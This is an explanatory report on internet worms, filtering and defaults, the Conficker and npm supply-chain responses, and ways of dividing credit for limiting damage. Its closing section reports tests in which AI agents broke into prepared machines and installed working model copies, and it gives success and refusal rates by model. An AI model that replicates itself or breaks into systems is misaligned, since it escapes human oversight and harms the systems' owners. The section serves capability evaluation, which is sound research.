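### Filters set up by hand

While the White House was moving its site, network operators were trying to stop Code Red from spreading. Some blocked all incoming web traffic, which also cut visitors off from their own websites. Others blocked outgoing web connections from infected machines. Cisco's network equipment had a feature that dropped messages containing text characteristic of the worm, so a site could keep the worm out and still receive visitors. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues judged that these measures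 gave some parts of the internet limited protection but did not halt the worm.

Slammer was much easier to filter. Every message on the internet carries a port number, which tells the receiving machine which program the message is for. All of Slammer's messages went to one port that had almost no other important use across the internet. Operators could block that port with existing equipment, and those who did lost hardly any legitimate traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that filtering could have done more harm than the worm if Slammer had used the port for web pages.

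Even in these ideal conditions, the filters came too late to prevent infections and only relieved the congestion. Filtering after the peak is therefore more useful against a worm that harms the network than against one that harms the machines it infects, and it would not have helped Witty's victims.

### How fast a filter has to be

*Internet Quarantine* is a simulation study of how good a filtering system would have to be to contain a worm. Moore and colleagues scattered 360,000 vulnerable machines, roughly as many as Code Red infected, among the 4.3 billion internet addresses, and had each infected machine try ten addresses a second. They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95% of runs stayed below. They called a defence completely effective if no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

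The study compares two kinds of filter. Address blocking drops everything from a machine known to be infected. Content filtering drops any message that matches a known sample of the worm, whichever machine sends it. Reaction time is the time from infection until the filter is working at every defender.

If every machine on the internet took part, address blocking contained the worm when the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering contained it when the reaction time was under two hours.

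The 20-minute figure follows from the growth equation. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, a copy has to try about 11,900 addresses to hit one, which takes just under 20 minutes at ten a second. If defenders block each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The same threshold applies to a worm that crashes its own hosts. Content filtering allows more time because defenders can block every copy once they have captured one, whereas address blocking has to start again with each newly infected machine.

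The simulated worm spread faster than the real one, with a K of about 3 an hour compared with the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues measured for Code Red. At 1.8, defenders would have had 33 minutes to block addresses, and an average outbreak would have taken about four and a half hours to infect 1% of the machines. Researchers first saw the fast version at about 10:00 UTC, so content filters would have had to be working everywhere by about 14:30. People could perhaps have noticed the worm and written a filter by then, but they had no way to install it everywhere.

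Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If each copy tries 100 addresses a second, defenders who want to hold the worm to 10% of the vulnerable machines have to start address blocking within three minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, they have to start content filtering within two minutes. Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 a second. With a K of 7 a minute and 75,000 vulnerable machines, Slammer would have infected 1% of those machines in a little under a minute.

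### Who has to install it

These results assume that everyone takes part. To test partial participation, Moore and colleagues built a map of the internet from a routing table recorded on 19 July 2001, the day of the main Code Red outbreak. The map contained 11,582 separately run networks, and they assigned 338,652 machines infected by Code Red to their networks. They then gave selected networks a content filter with a two-hour reaction time, which had been fast enough when everyone took part.

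| Who filters | Paths between vulnerable machines that the filters cover | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of 75% of all networks, chosen at random | 74.6% | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected providers | 95.0% | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected providers | 98.2% | Less than 5% |

A few large providers can filter a worm more effectively than thousands of small networks because most traffic between small networks passes through the large ones. If half of the networks, more than 5,000, filtered at their customers' connections, they could not hold even a worm as slow as Code Red to 10%.

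Even filtering by the 100 best-connected providers could not contain a faster worm. When each copy tried 100 addresses a second, at least 18% of the vulnerable machines were infected however quickly the providers reacted. Their filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but by the time the filters switched on, enough copies were running to spread through the remaining paths.

The assumptions mostly favour the defenders. The filters never mistake legitimate traffic for the worm, the alert reaches every participant at the same moment, and every copy of the worm looks the same. Two other assumptions favour the worm. Unlike Slammer, it never clogs the network, and no owner patches a machine during the 24 hours. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenders would need a system that detects a worm and starts filtering automatically within minutes, on nearly all internet paths, and that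 building one would be very hard. Nobody is known to have built one for the whole internet.

### Defences that were already in place

A filter that is already running when a worm appears can act without delay, because nobody has to notice the outbreak first. Two such filters spread to most homes in the years after Code Red.

The first was a side effect of the shortage of internet addresses. Providers usually gave each household only one, so home routers were built to share it among several computers. When a computer behind the router sends a request, the router records it and passes the reply back. An unrequested message, such as a worm's attempt to infect a machine, matches no recorded request, so the router drops it.

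The other was the firewall in Windows XP, which had been included since 2001 but was off unless the owner turned it on. In August 2004, a year after Blaster, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, an update that turned it on by default. The update also limited how many unanswered connection attempts a machine could have waiting at once, which slows a scanning worm on machines it has already infected. Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard had proposed a related limit in 2002. According to *Internet Quarantine*, his version could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine had it, but the worm would still spread exponentially.

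Routers and firewalls can reduce the number of vulnerable machines a worm can reach without repairing any of them. If they had hidden nine in ten of Code Red's victims, K, the rate at which each infected machine initially compromised others, would have fallen from 1.8 an hour to 0.18. The worm would have needed about 58 hours to infect half of the remaining 36,000 machines, compared with seven hours to infect half of the full 360,000.

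It is hard to measure how much these defences achieved. Sasser, which spread in the spring of 2004, was probably the last big worm to move among home Windows computers as Blaster had. Zotob, in 2005, mainly hit Windows 2000, which did not have the new firewall. The timing is consistent with the defences having worked, but over the same years attackers were turning from showing off to making money, and automatic updates were becoming common. Any of these could explain part of the change.

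The protection also stops at the edge of the network. Offices usually let their own computers share files, and a firewall that allows this may let a worm through as well. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all did much of their spreading inside organisations. Devices connected directly to the internet also remained exposed, and in 2016 Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of them, including many cameras and home routers.

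### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders could easily have shut down a fixed web address for sending instructions to machines infected with Conficker, so each machine calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day and tried to contact them. The worm's operators had to register only one of these addresses to reach the machines. But researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could calculate the same lists in advance and register the addresses first.

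The worm had a long head start. For most of 20 November 2008, SRI International, a Californian research institute, saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to connect to its unused internet addresses. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour. By late December, SRI estimated that the first version had infected between 1 and 1.5 million machines. Several researchers were registering domain names one at a time and paying for them out of their own budgets.

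The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how this became a coordinated effort. At the end of January, Microsoft asked the company that ran addresses ending in .biz to help block the worm's addresses. The company asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request before, but it agreed. Most of the working group's core members came together at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. By the time Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, the group had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days and pointed them at sinkholes. China's registry joined soon after the group asked it to.

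The group had to secure every address, because a single miss could let the operators update the worm. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) reports that the operators registered some addresses before the group could. On 10 and 17 March, two addresses stayed unregistered because of human error. In all, nearly a million machines updated themselves to a new version of the worm, which was designed to get round the group's work.

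From 1 April, the new version calculated 50,000 addresses a day under more than a hundred national and general endings. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. According to SecurityWeek (2011), the national endings were the hardest part because their registries, unlike those for .org or .info, generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and local law sometimes prevented them from blocking an address, but most cooperated. On 1 April the group blocked every address, and the worm did nothing unusual.

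A missed address would also have mattered less with the new version. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so one missed address would have reached about one machine in a hundred that day. With the older versions, it could have reached nearly all of them. This may be one reason many members thought blocking the older versions was more important. The larger problem with the new version was that infected machines could also pass instructions directly to one another, and the operators used that route a week later.

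Some of the worm's addresses belonged to real businesses. One that the worm was due to contact on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to the group's servers to avoid a flood of requests from millions of infected machines. The group also had a few legitimate sites taken down by mistake and restored them when the owners complained. No regulator had authorized its members to take sites down.

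### What the group thought of its own work

The Rendon Group, a communications company, wrote its account under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 15 members of the working group, and the members reviewed the draft, so the account is largely a self-assessment. All but one of those interviewed thought the working group had succeeded, fully or with qualifications, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They gave most of the credit to ICANN and the national registries.

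The claim about preventing an attack is more plausible than the claim about slowing the worm. Conficker could spread without its operators, so registering addresses could not stop new infections. In May 2009 Symantec still estimated 50,000 infections a day, some of them repeats. But the group did keep the operators away from most of the machines already infected, which limited the possible harm per machine.

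The members conceded that a determined author would eventually have found a mistake to exploit. If they were right, the group succeeded partly because the operators gave up.

The members were much harsher about cleaning up infected machines. Those who considered cleanup one of the group's goals used phrases such as "absolute failure", and at least five million computers still had the worm when they spoke. The group had no organised way to reach internet providers, which knew which of their customers were infected. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government had funded SRI's analysis of the worm.

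The effort was also hard to sustain. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, and several described burnout. Infected machines tried new addresses every day, so the registrations had to continue for as long as the machines stayed infected. By mid-2010 the Conficker group had blocked several million addresses, whereas stopping WannaCry's main outbreak took only one. Some national registries had said they would no longer help with the new version of Conficker. The group knew it might have to give up, because defenders had used the same method against Srizbi, an earlier network of hijacked machines, and had stopped because of the cost.

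### A worm in a software registry

Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs npm, so one organisation controls the route by which the worm spreads. When a developer installs an infected package, Shai-Hulud searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it finds any that allow publishing on npm, it uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. The worm spreads only when an infected package is installed, but automated systems install packages all day without anyone watching.

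The simulations in *Internet Quarantine* suggested that filters had to cover nearly every path between vulnerable machines. On npm, nearly every copy of a worm has to pass through the registry, so GitHub alone can do the filtering that would have required dozens of large internet providers in 2001.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. According to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that matched known features of the malware. Removing packages resembles address blocking, since each newly infected package has to be found. Blocking matching uploads is content filtering, which has the same advantage here as in the simulations, because one sample is enough to stop every identical copy.

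GitHub believes that without this action and the work of package maintainers, the worm could have caused an "endless stream of attacks". GitHub has an interest in saying so, but the claim is reasonable, because stopping the uploads stopped the worm from spreading through npm. Most earlier responses had only reduced the damage from a worm that had already spread.

Deleting packages did not clean the machines that had already installed them or recover the stolen tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that attackers could keep tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. A second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, had already appeared. It stole a wider range of secrets, was harder to detect and contained code that could destroy data. GitHub thought the short interval between the waves showed that the attackers were studying the defences.

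### ChainDrop and the new defaults

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0, began spreading on 4 August 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the security company StepSecurity counted 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours, or about nine a minute.

CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages and Aikido, a Belgian security company, counted at least 868. The counts differ because the worm republished many old versions of the same packages. The packages were downloaded about two billion times a month in total, but this measures their popularity, not how many people installed an infected version. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten separate environments. It also found 453 public GitHub pages that matched the worm's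 way of storing stolen data, all of which were gone by the time it published.

Defenders could not have cut ChainDrop off from its operators by registering addresses, as the Conficker group did, because infected machines looked up their controller's current address on a public blockchain, a shared record that no registry can edit. On the evening of 4 August, the operators changed that address with a single entry. Defenders could still remove infected packages from npm, which limited the spread, and cancel stolen tokens. Two days after the campaign began, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) still described it as active.

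By then GitHub had been adding standing defences for months. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Since May, maintainers have been able to require a person to approve each release, so a stolen token is not enough to publish one. They have to choose this option.
- Since June, npm has frozen an important account for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code.
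- From its twelfth version, the npm program no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user approves them. Shai-Hulud relied on these scripts.
- Since July, GitHub's update tool has waited three days before it suggests a new version of a package, except for security fixes.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults* (2026) observes that many of these changes alter the default instead of adding an option. Turning on the Windows firewall by default likewise protected people who would never have turned it on themselves. But a new default protects only people who have the new version, so it has to spread through much the same slow process as a patch.

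The three-day wait also conflicts with the advice to install updates quickly. Exempting security fixes removes most of the conflict, provided that attackers cannot pass off an infected release as a security fix. The wait can help even if nobody installs a new package during it, because security companies scan new packages automatically.

Filtering by content has been less reliable. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm began on 28 July to scan every new package before anyone could install it, and the scan usually takes about five minutes. ChainDrop started a week later. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September Aikido found four new releases carrying a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented, so the scan had let through a known worm.

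*Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a case from 8 October. Researchers found an infected release of a package from Tensorlake, a cloud company, about 11 minutes after its publication, and npm later removed it. The package had around 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. Each of those downloads could still have given the attackers a developer's tokens, which they could have used to start again. Cancelling the tokens was also risky, because in some circumstances the malware could respond by wiping the victim's files.

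## Dividing the credit between attackers, luck and defenders

Conficker did little harm to most of the millions of machines it infected, and there are two good explanations. Its operators may never have wanted more than modest profits, and the Conficker Working Group cut them off from most of the machines. If either explanation would have been enough alone, removing just one would have changed nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither deserves any credit. Most outbreaks have the same problem, because several limits usually applied at once.

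### An invented example

Suppose that a worm would do 100 units of damage if nothing limited it, and that the two possible limits are an author with modest goals and defenders who patch and filter. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Limits in place | Damage |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Modest goals only | 20 |
| Defence only | 50 |
| Both | 10 |

Together the two limits prevent 90 units of damage. Adding the limits one at a time and crediting each with the drop in damage gives a split that depends on the order. If the modest goals come first, they cut the damage from 100 to 20 and defence then cuts it from 20 to 10, so goals get 80 and defence gets 10. If defence comes first, it gets 50 and goals get 40.

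Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two results. Goals then get 60, halfway between 80 and 40, and defence gets 30, halfway between 10 and 50. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

The other calculation starts with both limits in place, as they are today, and removes one. Damage rises from 10 to 50 without the modest goals, and from 10 to 20 without defence. These increases of 40 and 10 account for only 50 of the 90 units. Either limit alone would prevent the remaining 40 units, so that damage appears only if both limits are removed. Averaging the two calculations splits those 40 units equally, giving goals 40 + 20 and defence 10 + 20.

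Averaging divides the credit for past outcomes. Removing a limit is more useful for judging a new attacker because it shows how much damage to expect if that limit fails. An attacker who wants to destroy as much as possible isn't held back by modest goals but still faces the same defences, so the expected damage is 50, five times today's. Knowing that defence earned a third of the credit isn't enough to calculate this. If the attacker could also get past the defences, the damage would be 100.

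In the example, modest goals divide the damage by five and defence divides it by two. The order in which they are counted doesn't change these ratios, because the two limits affect different factors, such as harm per machine and number of machines, which multiply. Limits that affect the same factor can overlap completely, as they may have done with Conficker. If damage were 100 with no limits and 10 with either one or both, removing only one would change nothing, and averaging over the two orders would credit each with preventing 45.

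### Why real outbreaks have no such numbers

Dividing the credit among limits requires a damage figure for every combination of limits present or absent. Two limits have four combinations, and the six possible limits on worms (goals, coding errors, chance, patching, filtering and coordinated response) have 64. We can observe the damage only for the combination that occurred, so the other 63 figures have to come from models or from comparisons between outbreaks.

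CyberCube's study of WannaCry is one of the few attempts to divide the credit. It changed one condition at a time. The last change, giving the worm better code, multiplied the number of American companies attacked by 4.5, adding about 26,300. If that change had come right after the first one, when the model had about 3,300 companies under attack, the same factor would have added only about 11,600. The poor code therefore gets more than twice as much credit for limiting the attack when it is fixed last as when it is fixed second. This makes the ratio safer to use than the number of companies, although nobody knows whether the ratio would have stayed the same in a different order.

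### What set each peak and what ended each outbreak

Since the numbers are missing, the table lists only the main limit on each outbreak's peak (the largest number of machines infected) and the main reason it stopped spreading. High confidence means that measurements or the worm's own code directly support the judgement. Medium means that the evidence fits the judgement, but another limit may have mattered as much. Low means that several explanations fit about equally well.

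| Outbreak | What set the peak | Confidence | What ended it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | It could run on only two kinds of computer | Medium | Fixes and disconnected sites | High |
| Code Red | It ran out of unpatched servers | High | A date check in its code, then patching | High |
| Slammer | It ran out of unpatched servers | High | Filtering, then patching | Medium |
| Blaster | Patching, firewalls or slow code | Low | Years of patching and cleaning | Medium |
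| Witty | Its author attacked a rarely used product | High | It crashed the machines it ran on | Medium |
| Conficker | Patching | Medium | Replacement of old computers | Medium |
| Stuxnet | It could not spread across the open internet | Medium | An expiry date in its code | Medium |
| WannaCry | The kill switch | Medium | The kill switch, then patching | High |
| NotPetya | It entered through one country's tax software | High | It ran out of connected machines | Medium |

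Code Red and Slammer each infected nearly every vulnerable machine, so the number of vulnerable machines set the peak. Patching's share of the credit is less clear, because nobody counted how many owners had installed the fix beforehand. As a rough guide, about 40% of the OpenSSL servers that Rescorla followed had the fix after a month. If owners of Microsoft web servers were equally quick, Code Red would have infected about 600,000 machines without the patch, 1.7 times the actual 359,000. Whatever the patching rate, the factor cannot have been more than 28, because there were only about ten million of these servers.

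Weaver and colleagues gave patching more credit, writing in 2003 that earlier scanning worms had infected relatively few machines because they attacked very small populations or used flaws that most owners had already fixed. Conficker fits this explanation well. About two thirds of Windows machines had the patch by January 2009, so the patch had removed most of the worm's possible victims. Confidence in this conclusion is only medium because the worm also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, which the patch did not affect.

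For Blaster, even the number of victims is uncertain, with estimates from 100,000 to more than 423,000. Owners had 26 days to install the patch before the worm appeared, some home computers were behind routers, and the worm's code was slow. There is no good way to separate how much each of these limited the damage.

Witty, Stuxnet and NotPetya stayed within limits their creators chose. The peaks of Witty and NotPetya are the easiest to explain, because Witty infected about nine tenths of the few machines vulnerable to it and NotPetya did not scan the internet for victims. Confidence in this explanation is only medium for Stuxnet, because nobody knows how many more machines it would have reached if Symantec and other companies had not found it in 2010.

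The Morris worm attacked only Sun-3 and VAX computers, according to eWeek. Other limits may have mattered too, because some sites disconnected during the first night and no one knows how many Sun-3 and VAX computers had the flaws it exploited. There is better evidence on how the outbreak ended. By noon on 4 November, less than two days after the release, programmers at MIT and Berkeley had worked out everything the worm did, and most infected systems were running again within days. The cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents.

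Confidence about WannaCry's peak is medium because the judgment depends on how far the worm would have spread without the kill switch, and those estimates come from companies with an interest in a high figure. There is much less doubt that the kill switch ended the main outbreak.

Code Red's date check temporarily stopped the worm's spread at midnight on 19 July. Staniford and colleagues found that some infected machines had the wrong date, so they kept spreading the worm and restarted it everywhere on 1 August. It came back every month after that, and defenders had to stop it by patching machines. It is uncertain what ended Witty, because filtering and crashes both reduced its traffic, though only the crashes removed the worm from machines.

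Defenders did more to end outbreaks than to limit their peaks. Patching probably lowered four of the peaks, but the work people did after a worm appeared mostly shortened the outbreak or reduced congestion.

Damage depends on the harm done to each machine as well as the peak number of machines infected. Morris, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Conficker and Stuxnet destroyed no data on ordinary machines, mainly because their code had no instructions to do so. Weaver and colleagues noted that having no payload, or a broken one, was by far the most common case. They also thought that a well-made, truly destructive worm would take more patience and care than most attackers have. If they were right, attackers' lack of competence limited the damage, as did their unwillingness to do harm.

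The worm's design greatly limited the damage in eight of the nine outbreaks, counting Witty and NotPetya, whose authors chose narrow targets. Code Red's design probably limited the damage much more than the patch did. A patch that cut the victims from 600,000 to 359,000 prevented two fifths of the damage, while wiping the disks of 359,000 servers would have cost their owners many times as much as restarting them.

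### Why internet-wide worms became rare after 2004

The table understates the defenders' contribution because it lists only large outbreaks, leaving out worms that defences stopped early or deterred people from writing. Looking at the years after 2004 helps to correct this.

From July 2001 to the spring of 2004, at least seven worms spread widely by scanning the internet: Code Red, Code Red II, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster, Witty and Sasser. Only about three of similar importance appeared in the next 13 years: Conficker, Mirai and WannaCry.

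Seltzer (2006), in *The End of the Worm Era*, described the change while it was happening. In the summer of 2006, Microsoft announced a Windows flaw of the same dangerous kind that Blaster and Sasser had exploited. By then, attackers usually had working code within a day or two of such an announcement. Yet Wargbot, the main worm that exploited the new flaw, stayed small, and Seltzer thought anyone it could infect probably already had plenty of other malware.

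Seltzer credited cheap home routers and the firewall that Windows XP Service Pack 2 turned on by default. His best evidence was a Microsoft study of its removal tool, which deletes malicious programs from Windows computers. In March 2006, 3% of the removals were on machines with Service Pack 2 and 63% were on machines with older versions of Windows XP. Machines with Service Pack 2 must have been at lower risk, because the older versions can't have been 21 times as common when nearly every new computer had come with Service Pack 2 for some time.

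This shows that machines with Service Pack 2 were safer, but the firewall may not have been the only reason. People who install a large update are probably more careful in other ways, and the update contained many improvements besides the firewall.

The timing of the drop in scanning is better evidence that defenders deserve credit. Symantec saw an average of 30,000 hijacked machines a day scanning for others in the first half of 2004, and 5,000 a day in the second half, according to CRN's *Symantec*. Most of the drop came in mid-August, with a steep fall on the 19th. Microsoft had launched Windows XP Service Pack 2 on 6 August and was releasing it in stages. The update is a more likely cause than thousands of criminals changing their business in the same two weeks.

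But the number of scanning machines could have fallen even if the number of hijacked ones had not. Service Pack 2's limit on connection attempts would have slowed the scanning from machines that were still infected. The Honeynet Project, a group of researchers who set up computers for attackers to break into, estimated in early 2005 that criminals controlled as many as a million machines. Both counts could be right if the hijacked machines had stopped scanning.

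### Were criminals simply quieter?

The other explanation is that attackers stopped wanting large, noticeable outbreaks. Hogan, a virus researcher quoted by The Register (2004), said that profit had replaced notoriety as the main motive. He thought that mass-mailing programs attract attention, while criminals increasingly wanted to stay hidden. The money came from renting out networks of hijacked machines, called botnets. Schneier on Security's *Attack Trends* describes criminals who sold access to spammers and to people running password scams, or who threatened to flood gambling websites with traffic unless the owners paid. Kaspersky's *Where have all those malware epidemics gone?* adds that Slammer and the other global worms earned their writers nothing.

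Mass attacks may also do less harm than they could for economic reasons. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft research report, tries to explain why most internet users are unharmed each year even though many of them are easy to attack. It argues that someone who attacks millions of people needs to make a profit on average, so a trick that works on only a few of them is not worth trying on everyone. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, add that preparing an attack on a new flaw has a high fixed cost. In their model, which they tested on records of two million attacks, this leads attackers to put off using new flaws.

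Cost does not explain Wargbot very well, because code to exploit the flaw was available almost at once. Neither argument applies to someone who isn't trying to make money, such as whoever wrote Witty.

Attackers who want money can still use worms. In early 2005, after the scanning had dropped, Enterprise Systems Journal's *Your Next Battle Front* (2005) reported that Kaspersky still regarded network worms as the biggest malware threat to organisations because attackers used them to build botnets. Email worms were disappearing, but network worms with hidden control programs were becoming more common.

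If criminals had lost interest in scanning worms, such worms should have been rare even where the new defaults did not apply. If the defaults had stopped the worms, criminals should have kept using them wherever machines were still exposed. Mirai supports the second explanation. It scanned the whole internet for devices that still had weak factory passwords. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) points out that there was hardly any way to send these devices a security update, and that Mirai's operators used them to flood websites and game servers on an unprecedented scale. Like the criminals of 2005, they wanted a botnet, and a scanning worm was still a good way to build one.

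Email worms are evidence for the other side. They faded in the same years, but a firewall that blocks incoming connections does nothing against a message that the owner opens, so something else must have stopped them. Hogan mentioned that mass mailings attracted attention and that people had learned not to click on attachments.

About 82% of the losses in Johansmeyer's list of costly events since 1998 fall in the years up to 2004, which he takes as a sign that the internet became safer as it matured. But email programs such as SoBig, MyDoom and Klez caused nearly all of those losses. The network worms Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser account for only about $11 billion of the $293 billion. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $34 billion, so on his figures network worms did about three times as much damage after 2004 as before. The estimates are poor, so the safest conclusion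 is that large network worms became rarer but their total cost did not clearly fall.

The explanations also depend on each other. Once routers and firewalls blocked incoming connections, criminals had a good reason to look for victims who would connect to them. According to ACM Queue, when a browser visits an infected web page, the browser itself fetches the malicious program, and to a firewall this looks much like ordinary browsing. So the better defaults probably caused some of the move to quieter methods.

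The defaults seem to better explain why worms stopped sweeping through home Windows computers, because they fit both the sudden drop in August 2004 and the return of scanning with Mirai. The profit motive better explains why hijacked machines mostly kept working. The defaults therefore reduced the number of machines reached, while the profit motive reduced the harm to each one. Firewalls would still hinder an attacker who wanted to cause destruction, but the profit motive would not.

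Quicker repair may also have helped. According to a Microsoft manager quoted in eWeek's *Sasser*, recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, which came nine months later. The firewall cannot have been the reason, because Service Pack 2 was not out yet. She credited a planned procedure for handling incidents. After Blaster, the company had also developed a removal tool that owners could run with a click.

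### The $50 billion worm

All of this evidence concerns damage with some limits in place. The nearest thing to an estimate with almost none is *A Worst-Case Worm*, a 2004 paper by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the study of Slammer. It tries to estimate what the worst plausible worm would cost the United States, so that governments and companies could judge how much to spend on defence. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reported that their hypothetical worm attacked widely used Windows services and infected about 50 million machines. Damage of $50 billion would be about $1,000 a machine.

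No real worm has done nearly as much damage as the imaginary one would. In 2025 dollars, by Johansmeyer's inflation adjustment, the imaginary worm would cost about $96 billion in the United States alone, while NotPetya, the costliest of the nine, cost $13 billion worldwide. The imaginary worm would also cost more than twice as much as the five worms with published estimates combined.

The gap may be even wider, because NotPetya's $10 billion is doubtful. The security company Cybereason added up the losses that companies had reported by the end of 2017 and got $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. The review expected the real cost to be much higher, especially in the countries around Russia, where fewer victims publish their accounts.

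Bekker called Weaver and Paxson's calculation crude, and its range was wide. Sean Donelan's message to a mailing list for network operators, *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (2004), gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion. Donelan suspected that even the low end was too high. He wrote that many people rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, so companies had already allowed for the cost.

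Donelan's objection has some force for home computers that hold nothing important. It is weaker when 50 million machines fail in the same week, because people who plan to rebuild one computer on a quiet weekend have not planned for that. He also left out the data, which would survive a routine rebuild but not a destructive worm.

A bigger problem is that the estimate does not fit the cost figures for real worms. Code Red destroyed no data, yet its estimated cost works out at about $7,200 a machine. Weaver and Paxson's worm carries a highly destructive payload but costs only $1,000 a machine. At Code Red's rate, it would cost $360 billion. Either the estimates for real worms are much too high or the worst case is much too low, and the first seems more likely given how firms such as Mi2g produced their numbers. By the time Donelan wrote, Mi2g's estimate for SoBig, which destroyed nothing, was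 $37.1 billion, nearly three quarters of the cost of Weaver and Paxson's plausible worst case.

If the published figures are too high, real worms fell even further short of the worst case than they seem to have, and the limits deserve more credit overall, but this doesn't help divide that credit. The comparison does suggest that reach mattered a great deal, since Weaver and Paxson's worst-case worm infects about 140 times as many machines as Code Red did.

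Later worst-case estimates have been larger. In 2019 a research project on cyber risk modelled a fictional ransomware attack called Bashe, which hit 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and cost almost $200 billion worldwide, according to the University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*. This estimate is hard to compare with the earlier figure because it covers the whole world and counts businesses instead of machines.

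The 2004 estimate is also out of date. Three months after the paper appeared, Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, which would have protected many of the home computers among the 50 million in the estimate from the paper's worm. The firewall would have helped much less inside company networks, where WannaCry and NotPetya later did much of their spreading.

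## What tests of self-copying AI have shown

The nine worms could spread only in the ways their programmers had written into them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out and reacts to the result, so it can try something else when an approach fails. An AI replicator is an agent that can spread working copies of itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). The evidence so far comes from tests on machines that researchers prepared for the purpose.

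### Separate steps and whole runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that success on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the institute's December 2025 report and describes RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that scored each step of replication separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But an agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of five steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

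Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, using two simulated machines in each run. An agent on one machine received a single written instruction to break into the other and set up a working AI model there, and no further help. The target ran a website with one deliberately simple flaw. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen, so the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they set up a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The last number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

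| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
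| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break in and install another developer's model. The best result for a model copying itself is 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it changes some results a lot. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its runs. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. Air and colleagues do not rely on refusals as a defence for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads such a model can train it not to refuse.

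The samples are so small that the equal scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are only weak evidence that the two models succeed equally often. With 12 successes in 36 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance.

Most of that rise came from the models getting better at setting up the copy. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 runs that it did not refuse and produced six. The researchers had made the break-in easy, so their results are better evidence about installing a model than about getting past real security.

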